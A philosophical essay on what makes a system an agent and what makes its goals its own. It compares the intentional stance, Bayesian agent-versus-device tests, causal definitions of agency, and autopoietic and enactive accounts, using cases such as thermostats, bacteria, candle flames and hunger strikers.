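If having a goal means being usefully described as having one, agency seems to depend on who is doing the describing. An engineer can explain a thermostat without mentioning wants, but someone who knows nothing about wiring may find it helpful to describe the thermostat as wanting something. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested a more extreme case, in which Martians find us as simple as engineers find thermostats and can predict everything we do from the movements of particles. They would never need to treat us as having beliefs, which raises the question of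 whether we would have any from their point of view.

Dennett replies that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that whether it would succeed is an objective fact. He imagines the Martians watching a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors and predicting the exact movements of his fingers on the telephone and the vibrations of his vocal cords. But the stockbroker, or countless other people, could have placed the same order with countless different movements and had almost the same effect on the market. Martians who didn't see this would miss a real pattern, however accurate their predictions were.

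Dennett returned to the subject in *Real Patterns* (1991), whose central idea is that data contain a pattern if we can describe them more briefly than by listing every item. Suppose a picture has 900 dots, in alternating blocks of ten black and ten white, but a few dots are the wrong colour. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, we can state the rule and then give the position of each exception in about ten bits, for a total of little more than 90 bits. If the colour of each dot were random, the rule would save us nothing. A pattern can exist even if nobody has found the shorter description.

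Dung takes the same view of the minimal goal-directedness that his account requires of every agent. He holds that it consists of objective patterns in behaviour that we can see only by taking the intentional stance.

Philosophers disagree about how real this makes beliefs and goals. Dennett accepts that two interpretations of a person may sometimes be equally good, in which case there is no fact about which is correct. Millhouse (2021) looks for a more realist criterion, and asks how difficult it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short program should be able to interpret the system that way. Interpreting a rolling stone as playing chess would take a longer program, because the program would have to supply the chess moves itself.

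I think Dennett's reply answers the charge that goals exist only in the observer's mind, but it is less successful at showing that thermostats have goals. Although the pattern in the thermostat's behaviour is real, we can describe it just as briefly in terms of negative feedback. Nobody has a comparably brief description of the stockbroker's behaviour that leaves out what he wants and believes.

### Agent or device?

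Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a calculation. Their method uses two kinds of hypothesis. A device hypothesis gives a rule that leads directly from inputs to outputs. An agent hypothesis specifies a goal, and assumes that the system usually takes one of the best available actions for reaching it. Each hypothesis assigns a probability to the actions that we observe. If we start by considering "agent" and "device" equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

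P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)].

Suppose a dot on a grid moves right ten times, towards a red square. Assume that each of these moves has a probability of 0.9 if the dot's goal is to reach the square, and 0.25 if it moves at random in four directions. The probability of all ten moves is then 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 if the dot has the goal and 0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.00000095 if it moves at random. The path is therefore about 366,000 times more probable if the dot has the goal than if it moves at random.

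But we have only compared a goal with random motion. A device that moves right with probability 0.9, wherever the red square is, would be just as likely to make these ten moves as a device with the goal, so the path gives us no reason to prefer either explanation.

To separate the two hypotheses, we put the dot two squares to the left of the red square, with a wall in between and a way round only above it. The dot goes up, right, right and down. The goal hypothesis gives each of these moves a probability of 0.9. The device hypothesis gives 0.9 to each move right but only 0.033 to the moves up and down, if we divide the remaining 0.1 equally among the other three directions. The detour favours the goal hypothesis by (0.9/0.033)², or about 729 to 1.

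A defender of the device description could add a rule for walls that produces exactly this detour. Orseau and colleagues discuss penalizing such additions by halving a hypothesis's prior probability for every extra bit in its description. Ten extra bits therefore put the hypothesis at an initial disadvantage of 1,024 to 1. If we then move the wall, the device description may need another rule, even though the goal hasn't changed.

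The experiments used a grid world with walls and four coloured balloons as the possible goals. Under the device hypotheses, the moving object's next move could depend only on its last move and whatever was directly in front of it. The results, converted into odds, were roughly as follows.

| Path | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
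| Turning whenever a wall is ahead | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
| Going straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The inefficient path counts as strong evidence of a goal because the balloon was hard to reach, and something that only reacted to walls would be unlikely to get there. The calculation assumes that every path comes from an agent or a device, so it can rate "device" the better explanation even when neither is any good, as the random path shows.

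The results also depend on which agents the observer allows for. On another path, the object set off for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. If the agent hypotheses didn't allow for a change of goal, the device explanation was better by about a trillion to 1. Once they did, the agent explanation of the same path was better by about 700 trillion to 1. I don't think this makes the result arbitrary, since people do change their minds and an observer who rules this out is making a mistake. But a poor choice of hypotheses can still produce very large odds.

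Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case. It can be described as a device ("if the temperature is below the setting, start heating") or as an agent ("keep the temperature close to the setting"), and the two descriptions are about equally simple. They contrast it with the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. This network can play well by reacting to each position without searching ahead. Describing it as a device would require an enormous list of numbers, but describing it as an agent that wants to win takes only a few words. By this test, a purely reactive mechanism can be an agent.

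### Changing what the actions do

Imagine a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. It stops the water as well as anything could, but it isn't trying to. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, argue that the method of Orseau and colleagues might mistake such a rock for an agent, because it is based only on what the system actually does. They propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if those actions had different effects. The rock isn't an agent under this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

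Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets so bad that the mouse goes the way it chooses only a quarter of the time. Its chance is then 0.30 if it chooses right and 0.70 if it chooses left. A mouse that wants the cheese and has learned about the ice will choose left, while a mouse that only has a habit of choosing right will still choose right.

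The mouse has to be able to find out about the change, perhaps over many trials, or its failure to adapt would not be evidence that it isn't an agent. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish changes made before a system settles on its policy from changes made afterwards, since only the earlier ones can reveal an agent. They represent the mouse's policy, the ice and the cheese's location as separate variables, and look for cases where changing the ice or the cheese's location changes the policy.

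We can try the same experiment on the thermostat by replacing its heater with a cooler. Suppose it is 5 °C outside and the cooler removes 3 °C per hour, as much as the heater used to add. When the room drops below 19.5 °C, the thermostat switches on the cooler. This makes the room colder, so the thermostat keeps the cooler on and the temperature drops towards −25 °C. Kenton and colleagues conclude that an existing thermostat is not an agent by their definition, because it doesn't adapt to such a change. But its designers would probably have designed it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent by that definition.

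"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. For most programs that learn from rewards, the training process counts as an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. The finished policy generally doesn't, because it no longer changes. An ordinary thermostat with Ashby's second loop, which reverses the wires when the room gets much too hot or cold, seems to meet the definition by itself, since it would adapt if its heater were replaced with a cooler.

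If we include the designers, we also have to count a rock together with a plumber's choice of it as an agent, provided the plumber chose it to fit the pipe and would have chosen a bigger one for a wider pipe. Yet the rock is no different from one that rolled into the pipe by accident. This suggests that the adaptation belongs to the plumber, so I doubt that we learn much about a thermostat by testing it together with its designers.

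A second difficulty is distinguishing between changing a policy and following it. When the heater wears out, the thermostat runs it more of the time. It responds to a change in what its actions do, but its rule stays the same. A person would never change her policy either if we described her whole life by one enormous rule that gave her action for every possible history. Kenton and colleagues therefore need a narrower notion of policy, and must decide which changes in behaviour change the rule and which only follow it.

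### Is agency relative to a frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that choices of this sort are unavoidable, and that agency is always relative to them. Their argument has six steps:

1. An agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal.
2. There are usually several plausible places to draw the boundary.
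3. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables we include in a causal model.
4. Whether it is meaningfully pursuing a goal depends on a principle for distinguishing meaningful goals from trivial ones.
5. Whether it adapts depends on which changes in behaviour we count as adaptation.
6. These choices are arbitrary, and together they make up a reference frame. A system is therefore an agent only relative to a frame.

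The list of conditions comes largely from a 2009 definition by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues. Someone who thinks agents need beliefs and intentions will reject the list, but Abel and colleagues expect their conclusion to hold for other definitions too.

Abel and colleagues illustrate the problem of boundaries with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick can count as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings. Similarly, we could include the heater in the thermostat or leave it out. But this shows only that there are several systems we could ask about. A lorry weighs more with its load than without it, and we don't conclude that weight is relative to an observer. We just have to say whether we are including the load. They anticipate that boundaries may seem a special case, and don't rest their argument on boundaries alone.

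A bird is the source of its wings' flapping, whereas a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. Abel and colleagues correctly point out that the method of Kenton and colleagues can find an agent with one choice of variables and fail to find one with another, which Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. But this doesn't show that agency is relative to the choice of variables, just as leaving a river off some maps doesn't show that it exists only relative to a map. To show that agency is relative, we would need two models that both include everything relevant and still disagree about whether there is an agent.

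The premise about goals is harder to dismiss. If a system values every outcome equally, any action is as good as any other, so this "goal" is consistent with anything a system could do. Abel and colleagues also mention a broken thermostat that always outputs "20 °C", which we could describe as having the goal of outputting that. They are right that behaviour alone does not rule out such goals and that we need a further principle.

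That doesn't make the principle arbitrary. We have good reason to ignore a goal that is compatible with any behavior, because it gives us no predictions. We can also intervene, as Kenton and colleagues do, by changing the effects of the broken thermostat's output and seeing whether the output ever changes in response. Similarly, infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of measurements of a planet's position, but we don't regard its path as a matter of choice.

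The word "adapt" is ambiguous. A thermostat adapts if we count any change in its output, but not if we count only changes in its rule. Choosing one of these meanings doesn't change any facts about the thermostat, and once we have chosen, anyone can check whether it adapts.

Even if we accept all these premises, they don't support such a general conclusion, because most of them concern only "many" or "nearly all" systems. An adult human might be an agent in every frame anybody would seriously propose, and there might be no such frame in which a stone is one. The comparison with physics also supports a weaker conclusion than the one Abel and colleagues draw. Speed is relative to a frame, but physicists can calculate the speed in one frame exactly from the speed in another. Abel and colleagues offer no such rules for agency, and leave both a precise definition of a frame and a formal proof to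 future work. They suggest we might choose frames by their power to predict or explain. If we did, the choice would no longer be arbitrary, and their view would be close to Dennett's.

### Is agency a natural kind?

A natural kind is a category that reflects how the world is, regardless of our interests. Gold is a standard example. Weeds are not a natural kind, because a plant counts as a weed when a gardener doesn't want it there. In 2026, people interested in AI safety debated on an online forum whether agency is more like gold or more like weeds.

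The case against agency as a natural kind starts with human beings. Our behaviour comes from a mix of impulses, emotions and rules of thumb, and calling us agents is a useful simplification. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that questions about whether someone remains the same person are really about other facts, such as how their mental life at one time is connected to their mental life at another. Perhaps questions about agency are likewise really about how a system makes decisions and carries them out. Once we know that, there may be nothing left to discover about whether it is an agent.

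On this view, treating agency as a natural kind risks mistaking a simplified model of agency for its true nature. One popular model is an agent that ranks all outcomes on a single scale and always aims for the highest. A common argument for this model is that other people could exploit anyone who didn't fit it. Suppose a woman can't rank a career as a good writer against one as a good lawyer. She might agree to swap writing for law, and then law for a slightly worse writing career than the one she gave up. But she can avoid this by refusing any swap that isn't a clear improvement, without ever putting the two careers on one scale.

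Critics replied that this argument is about rationality, and that many accounts of agency don't require agents to maximise anything. I think they are right. Showing that real agents aren't maximisers doesn't show that agency is merely a useful fiction. The critics also asked what counts as a natural kind. If a category qualifies by being useful in science, agency may be as natural as many other categories in biology. If it needs a perfectly sharp boundary, species probably don't qualify either. Another reply was that evolution makes agency a natural concept for organisms that can sense, move and manipulate things.

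A more moderate view is that agents form a cluster. Properties such as learning, planning and steering towards narrow targets often occur together, but there is no exact point at which a system has enough of them to count as an agent. This would help explain why people have struggled to agree on a definition. As *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* recounts, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings complained in 1995 that attempts to find a universally accepted definition had failed. They described a weak notion of agency, involving autonomy, perception, taking initiative and interacting with other agents, and a stronger one that adds human-like properties such as belief and obligation.

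If agency is a cluster of properties, the thermostat is a borderline case, and once we have described how it responds and when it fails to adapt, we needn't ask whether it is really an agent. The question would be more substantial if agency also required something with a clearer boundary, such as that the system helps to keep itself in existence, which doesn't seem to depend on how we choose to describe it.

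## What makes a goal the system's own

In a 1968 essay, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that an artefact has its identity only on loan. A clock counts as one thing, and as a clock, because people remember what clocks are and treat it accordingly. An organism's identity, Jonas wrote, is "owned by, not loaned to its subject." Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde take up his argument in *Defining Agency* (2009). We can apply the same argument to a machine's purposes. A thermostat's 20 °C setting comes from whoever turned the dial, and a torpedo's target from whoever fired it.

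Daniel Dennett describes a drinks machine built to accept quarters in the United States. Someone ships it to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight, thickness, diameter and metal as the American coin. Accepting a quarter-balboa was a mistake in the United States, but once a Panamanian drinks company has chosen the machine for its own customers, the mistake is accepting an American quarter. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so the standard by which it succeeds or fails seems to belong to the people around it.

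Philosophers have looked for the source of a system's own goals in what it has learned, in the natural selection of its ancestors, and in the work it does to stay in existence.

### Learning

Fred Dretske defended the appeal to learning in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). As Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains, Dretske counts a piece of behaviour as an action if it meets these conditions:

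1. Some internal state of the system correlates with a feature of its environment.
2. The system learns to behave in a certain way when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

Suppose a bird's visual system enters a particular state whenever a red pellet is in view. The bird pecks at a few pellets, finds them tasty, and learns to peck whenever it is in that state. It now pecks because the state indicates pellets, and nobody else set up that connection, whereas an engineer set up the corresponding one in the thermostat. Dretske also discusses the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Something in the plant must track the season, but evolution connected it to flower colour, so the change is not an action.

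Dennett objected that it is unclear why the connection has to come from learning rather than evolution or design. One can reply that plants and thermostats would otherwise be agents, but Butlin admits that this reply is unsatisfying, and it would hardly persuade someone who already thinks they are agents. Butlin grants Dretske the point and makes a different objection. AlexNet, a program from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, it received the correct label after each guess and adjusted itself to make that label more likely. It ended up with internal patterns that produce the answer "panda" because they correlate with pandas. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

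Butlin proposes that an agent must have learned to produce outputs for the sake of what they lead to. His example is a program that learned to play Atari games from the picture on the screen and the score. It keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of how many points it can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s*. After each action it corrects this estimate in the direction of

*R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

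where *R* is the reward it has just received, *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is its estimate for the best action in the new state, and *γ* is a discount for delay.

In a simple game, the player can take 2 points at once and finish, or take nothing and move to a second state where 10 points are available. Suppose *γ* is 0.9, all the estimates start at zero, and the program corrects by the full amount each time. The first time it collects the 10 points, it raises its estimate for that action to 10. The next time it moves to the second state, the correction is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. It now values the move at 9, so it will give up the immediate 2 points. AlexNet couldn't learn anything like this, because its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next.

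The program chooses actions for what they lead to, but this doesn't make scoring points its own goal. Its engineers chose the score as the reward, and if they had reversed the sign, the same program would have learned to lose. Similarly, the bird learned to peck at red pellets because they tasted good, but it presumably didn't learn to enjoy food in the first place. Learning can add new goals to a system that already has a standard of success, but it doesn't explain where the first standard came from.

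### Natural selection

Ruth Millikan's answer, which she developed in a 1984 book, can explain the bird's taste for food. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts helped their owners survive and reproduce by pumping, not by making noise. Pumping is therefore what a heart is for, and a heart that fails to pump is malfunctioning, whatever anyone thinks about it.

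An effect can explain why something persists without being its function. Butlin's example is a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. Having a function is also not enough for having a goal, since the heart has a function but is not an agent. Butlin suggests that some histories of learning or selection give functions to the parts of a system, whereas others give goals to the system as a whole.

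On this view, agents need a history, so Butlin accepts that a perfect replica of an adult human that emerged by chance from a swamp would not immediately be an agent. This is as hard to believe as the similar claim about the duplicate dart thrower.

The goals that natural selection gives an animal may not be the animal's own. Selection favours whatever led an animal's ancestors to leave descendants, including behaviour that kills the animal. A salmon that exhausts itself swimming upstream to spawn is doing what selection shaped it to do. If a system's own goals must be good for that system, then spawning is no more the salmon's own goal than keeping a room at 20 °C is the thermostat's.

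### Goals that somebody else installed

If a goal can't be ours because something else gave it to us, we have hardly any goals of our own. Evolution gave us hunger and fear, and other people gave us much of the rest. Suppose a woman's parents made her practise the violin from the age of four, and at thirty she wants to play well more than she wants anything else. We would normally say the ambition is hers.

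Dennett imagines a comparable case for machines, in which you want to see the twenty-fifth century and arrange to sleep in a capsule until 2401. To protect the capsule, you build a robot around it that can find energy, move away from danger and make its own plans as circumstances change. All its goals ultimately derive from your wish to survive. Dennett suggests that we are related to natural selection roughly as the robot is to you, because our bodies evolved as vehicles for copying genes. On this view, if the robot's goals are not its own because they are derived, our goals are not our own either.

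Evolution has no intentions, but that doesn't seem to be why our goals are our own rather than borrowed, since the violinist's parents did have intentions. If chemists assembled a bacterium, molecule by molecule, that was identical to one from a pond, both would need sugar and die without it. It is hard to believe that one would seek sugar for itself and the other for the chemists.

Stapleton and Froese (2015), in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea*, combine the appeal to design with a better argument. They point out that ordinary robots act as people designed or programmed them to, and that these robots don't act to satisfy needs of their own, so their existence doesn't depend on what they do. The examples of the violinist and the artificial bacterium undermine the point about design but not the one about needs, which concerns what a system is like now rather than who made it.

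### Autopoiesis

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for self-making, in the early 1970s. *I Act Therefore I Live* (Tomczyk, 2024) describes an autopoietic system as a network of processes whose products continuously regenerate the network and mark it off as a unit. In a cell, chemical reactions produce the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the reacting chemicals from drifting apart, so neither can last without the other. A car factory, by contrast, produces cars and depends on other firms to mend its roof and replace its machines.

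This suggests a reply to the claim that we draw the boundaries of agents wherever we like. A biologist can study one part of a bacterium, the whole bacterium, or the bacterium together with the dish it swims in. Stapleton and Froese observe that only the whole bacterium produces its own boundary, while the limits of the other two depend on the biologist's interests.

An autopoietic system is also precarious, which means that it would cease to exist if its own activity stopped. A stone persists without doing anything, and a thermostat is still a thermostat after ten years in a drawer. For Jonas, an organism differs from both because it has to act to preserve its identity. Frozen bacteria are an awkward case, since they can do nothing for years and then revive. A defender of Jonas can reply that freezing suspends the cell's decay along with its activity. But then the cell depends on its own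 activity to exist only at temperatures where it would otherwise decay.

Maturana and Varela's original theory did not infer purpose from precariousness. Supporters of the enactive approach, a school that studies minds by starting from the activity of living bodies, later did. On their view, if a cell will disintegrate unless certain reactions take place, then those reactions ought to take place, for the cell's own sake. *Living systems* compares the two positions and examines what could justify this inference, given that scientists normally avoid the language of purpose and value when they explain natural phenomena. A chemist, for example, can describe what happens to a cell when a reaction fails without saying that it ought not to have failed.

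Barrett argues that the 2002 paper by Andreas Weber and Varela that brought purpose into the theory made the notion of value highly ambiguous. He thinks later work clarified the connection between self-production and meaning but didn't remove the ambiguity. An engine, for example, needs oil to keep running, but we don't conclude that it has the goal of getting oil. We would expect something with that goal to at least do something about running low.

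### Adaptivity

Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, added the missing requirement. Autopoiesis is all or nothing, because a network either continues to produce itself or does not. Suppose a cell holds together as long as its internal sugar supply is above 2 units. The supply is now 6 units and dropping by 1 unit an hour. The cell is equally autopoietic at 5 units and at 3, and after four hours it begins to fall apart. If it cannot register the decline, nothing in its organisation makes 5 units better for it than 3.

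Di Paolo starts from the set of changes that a system can undergo without losing its organisation. The system is adaptive if it can detect when it is nearing the edge of that set and act in a way that tends to move it away. A cell, for example, might alter its internal chemistry to use another nutrient, or swim somewhere else. Stapleton and Froese note that some bacteria living inside other cells come close to being autopoietic without being adaptive, because their surroundings provide what they need and they don't have to move.

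Ashby's second loop acts only after an essential variable has gone outside its limits, which is too late if the organism dies at those limits. Di Paolo requires the system to respond to a tendency toward those limits, so things can go better or worse even for a cell in no immediate danger.

Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) describe such developments in *Enactive Approach* as extensions of the original theory and perhaps departures from it, so they think the popular label "autopoietic enactivism" may be misleading.

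### Individuality, asymmetry and normativity

Barandiaran and colleagues turned these ideas into a definition of agency. They complain that most definitions, including Russell and Norvig's, rely on notions such as perceiving and acting without explaining them. Their starting point, which they hope nobody will dispute, is that an agent is a system doing something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in an environment. They derive a condition for agency from each part of this description.

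The condition of individuality requires a system to define its own identity and so distinguish itself from its surroundings. A table, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because we find it convenient to group them. If an agent needed an observer to tell it apart from its surroundings, the observer, who is also an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that agents must define themselves as individuals.

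Their regress argument shows only that some agents must have an identity that no observer gave them. Other agents, perhaps including robots, might still have boundaries that people drew, just as some people can live on borrowed money as long as somebody has money to lend. To rule out such agents, we need Jonas's claim that a borrowed identity isn't good enough, and the regress doesn't establish it.

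Interactional asymmetry requires a system to be an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings. Supplying the energy is one way to be an active source, but it isn't necessary. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, points out that a whispered word carrying about 10⁻⁹ joules may set millions of people moving towards another country, whereas pushing them there would take between 10⁹ and 10¹⁵ joules. The people supply the difference themselves. A gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind, but it still directs its own flight.

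Statistics do not solve the problem either. We might look for changes in the system that regularly come before changes in its surroundings. Apart from a split second at the start, however, someone who dives off a cliff moves in much the same way as someone who falls off. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look for asymmetry in the conditions under which the system and its surroundings affect each other:

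d*S*/d*t* = *F*_Q(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*_Q(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*_T(*S*), where *p* belongs to *Q*.

*S* is the state of the system and *E* the state of its environment. The first two equations are symmetrical because each state affects how the other changes. *Q* stands for all the conditions that govern this interaction, and *p* for the ones that the system can alter. In the third equation, the system alters them for some interval *T*. The diver's muscles take her from standing on rock to falling through air, and after that gravity moves her. A bird that tilts a wing changes where the same wind will carry it. Like Frankfurt's driver coasting downhill, neither has to intervene all the time.

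To meet the normativity condition, a system must regulate the interaction according to a norm of its own. Parkinson's disease shows why asymmetry isn't enough. A person with the disease is clearly an individual, and her body is the source of her tremor, but the tremor isn't her action because she doesn't regulate it by any norm of her own. It can't go wrong in the way that a reach for a cup does when she misses. Planets likewise can't fail to follow the laws of nature.

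The table shows how Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases.

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Does the interaction meet a norm of its own? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell gaining or losing water by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
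| Kitten whose mother is warming it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food, guided by its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These verdicts concern particular interactions. The kitten isn't an agent in being warmed, but it presumably is one when it crawls towards its mother.

### A bacterium and a thermostat under the definition

The full definition, slightly simplified, says that a system *S* is an agent for a particular interaction with its environment if and only if:

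1. *S* is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other and helps at least one other to continue, and each of which would tend to run down in isolation;
2. the network depends on certain conditions in its environment; and
3. *S* alters the terms of the interaction in a way that helps to maintain some of the processes that make it up.

A bacterium's metabolism produces its membrane and the machinery that turns its flagella, the long filaments it swims with. The metabolism, membrane and machinery form a network in which each part would decay without the rest. The metabolism also depends on sugar in the surrounding water, but the sugar isn't part of the network because it doesn't depend on the metabolism. When the bacterium runs short of sugar, it changes how often its flagella reverse, which affects how often it turns and where it ends up. If it reaches more sugar, the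 network continues. The network makes the bacterium an individual and is also the source of its norms, because it determines what the bacterium needs.

Barandiaran and colleagues point out that the bacterium doesn't need any idea of where it is. It encounters only stronger and weaker concentrations, which tend to improve as it swims. It has no access to the path through space that we see it take.

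Even protocells, very simple cell-like systems that researchers build or simulate, may be agents. If water enters a protocell faster than it leaves, the membrane can burst. A protocell that only undergoes osmosis depends on its surroundings to stay intact, whereas one that pumps ions out through its membrane alters the flow of water and keeps itself intact. On this definition, the second protocell is an agent when it does this.

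The thermostat fails conditions 1 and 3. Its metal strip does not produce its switch, and neither would decay much faster without the other. It has a kind of asymmetry, because it alters the terms of its interaction with the room when it switches on the heater. But keeping the room at 20 °C does nothing to maintain the thermostat, which would survive at 10 °C. In a damp house, heating the room might stop the thermostat's contacts from rusting. Its activity would then help to preserve it, but it would still not be a network of processes that sustain one another.

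The third condition is awkward when an action fails. Julius Adler showed in the 1960s that the bacterium *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it cannot use as food. This does nothing for its metabolism, so on a strict reading the bacterium isn't an agent when it makes this mistake. That can't be right, because normativity requires agents to be able to fail. A better reading is that the alterations must usually help, and Barandiaran and colleagues do say that an agent alters its interactions systematically and repeatedly. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, distinguish establishing a norm from following one. We can then say that the metabolism of *E. coli* establishes a norm that its swimming sometimes fails to follow.

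Under Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, the agent as a whole must do the regulating. If a subsystem follows a fixed rule regardless of the state of the rest, they treat it as an external constraint on the agent. A reflex, such as the pupil's response to light, looks like a subsystem of this kind. But they admit that this part of their view is hard to spell out, and the pupil is a difficult case because it also widens when a person is excited, so it isn't completely independent of the rest of her.

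### Habits as self-maintaining systems

Barandiaran and colleagues treat being alive as sufficient for agency, at least when an organism has to regulate its interactions to survive, but not as necessary. The processes in the network could also be patterns of activity in a brain, loops of sensing and moving, or social customs.

A habit is the easiest example. Each time a man walks to work through the park, he becomes a little more likely to do so again. If he stops for long enough, the habit fades. The habit depends on an activity that it also helps to bring about, and it is precarious in roughly the way a metabolism is. It also needs certain conditions, such as an open park gate. Habits might explain goals that have little to do with staying alive. For example, a violinist maintains her way of playing by practising, and she can play well or badly by the standards of that way of playing.

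A simulation study at the University of Auckland applied the definition to habits of this kind. It connected a simple robot's sensors and motors to a medium that changed with use, so that the movements the robot had often made in a given situation became more likely in that situation. The study argued that some of the resulting patterns qualify as autonomous individuals and can adapt to environmental changes in ways that benefit their own viability. The candidate for agency is therefore a pattern of behaviour, not the robot, whose body needs no upkeep in the simulation.

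The study then compared this adaptation with two kinds of bacterial swimming. In one kind, receptors detect a chemical and steer the bacterium whether or not its metabolism can use that chemical. In the other, the state of the metabolism steers the bacterium. The difference matters to whether a goal is the system's own, because a pattern's behaviour is connected to its norm if the pattern's own weakening causes it to respond to a threat, but matches the norm only by luck if the response just happens to be useful.

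This account may give us too many agents. A woman's habit of biting her nails can maintain itself even though she wishes she didn't do it. If the habit has its own norm, biting her nails meets that norm but is a failure for her. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that autonomous systems can overlap and that one organism can have several levels of autonomy. But being part of a self-sustaining pattern isn't enough to make a goal *hers*. The pattern would also have to fit with her other patterns, or she would have to approve of it.

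Tomczyk extends the account to groups of people and to combinations of a person and a device. She argues that these can meet the three conditions without being alive, although they do so because of their living members. She also expects that an artificial autonomous system, if anyone creates one, would function just like an organism without being biologically alive.

### Candle flames and hurricanes

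A candle flame and a hurricane both keep themselves going, and both are precarious. The flame melts wax, which climbs the wick, vaporises and feeds the flame, while the rising hot air draws in fresh oxygen from below. The hurricane takes up heat and moisture from the sea, and its winds help it take up more. Tomczyk assumes that nobody would count either as an agent, and asks how a bacterium differs.

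Tomczyk reports Howard Pattee's answer that a system acts only if it can select between alternatives, and that otherwise its motion is just one state following another according to laws. This criterion is hard to apply because a bacterium's chemistry follows laws as strictly as a flame's. Tomczyk remarks that the thesis presupposes a kind of causation that originates in the system and goes beyond its law-governed dynamics. Few people who turn to self-maintenance for a scientific account of goals will want to assume that such causation exists.

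Adaptivity is a more modest answer, and a candle flame lacks it. When the wax runs low, the flame shrinks and goes out. Nothing in it detects the shortage and changes its behaviour in a way that might help. Stapleton and Froese make a similar argument about flocks of birds. A computer model can produce a convincing flock if each bird avoids collisions, matches its neighbours' velocity and stays near the centre. The flock exists exactly when the birds follow these rules. It can't survive to a greater or lesser degree, so it has nothing to regulate.

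Flames and hurricanes do have grades, however, because they can burn or blow more or less strongly. A modern candle even seems to regulate itself. Its braided wick curls over as it burns, so the tip is consumed and the flame does not grow too tall. To exclude the candle, we have to distinguish a regulated process from one that just happens to be stable, like the ball in the bowl. Some supporters of the account do this by requiring a regulatory subsystem that is partly independent of what it regulates. A bacterium's receptors and flagella meet this requirement because they can change what they do while its metabolism carries on.

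But the subsystem can't be too independent. If it followed a fixed rule regardless of the state of the rest of the system, it would be an external constraint, like the simplest kind of reflex. An agent's regulation therefore has to be separate enough from its other processes to exclude flames, but connected enough to them to exclude a person with a thermostat inside her. Chemotaxis that depends on metabolism falls within this range, but nobody has said exactly where the range begins and ends. Flames show that self-maintenance alone isn't sufficient for agency, but they don't refute the three-condition definition, which requires more than self-maintenance.

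### Hunger strikers and animals that die for their young

Other cases cast doubt on the claim that a system must maintain itself to have goals of its own. A prisoner who refuses food in protest is acting for a goal that is clearly his own, yet he is deliberately undermining the processes that keep him alive.

One reply is that the prisoner is maintaining something other than his body. The definition requires only that an agent's behaviour help to maintain *some* of the processes that constitute it, and Barandiaran and colleagues allow for norms that come from psychological or cultural forms of life. The prisoner may have been a campaigner for twenty years. If he gave in, his body would survive, but a way of life he has kept going by his own efforts might not.

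This reply is plausible for the campaigner but may explain too much. We could say that anyone who pursues a goal is maintaining her identity as a person who pursues it. The claim has content only if we can check independently that there was a self-sustaining pattern for the action to maintain. Sometimes there was no such pattern, as when a man who has never thought much about courage runs into a burning house to save a stranger and dies. A smoker who decides to quit is trying to destroy one of her most robust self-sustaining patterns, and may not yet have another to replace it.

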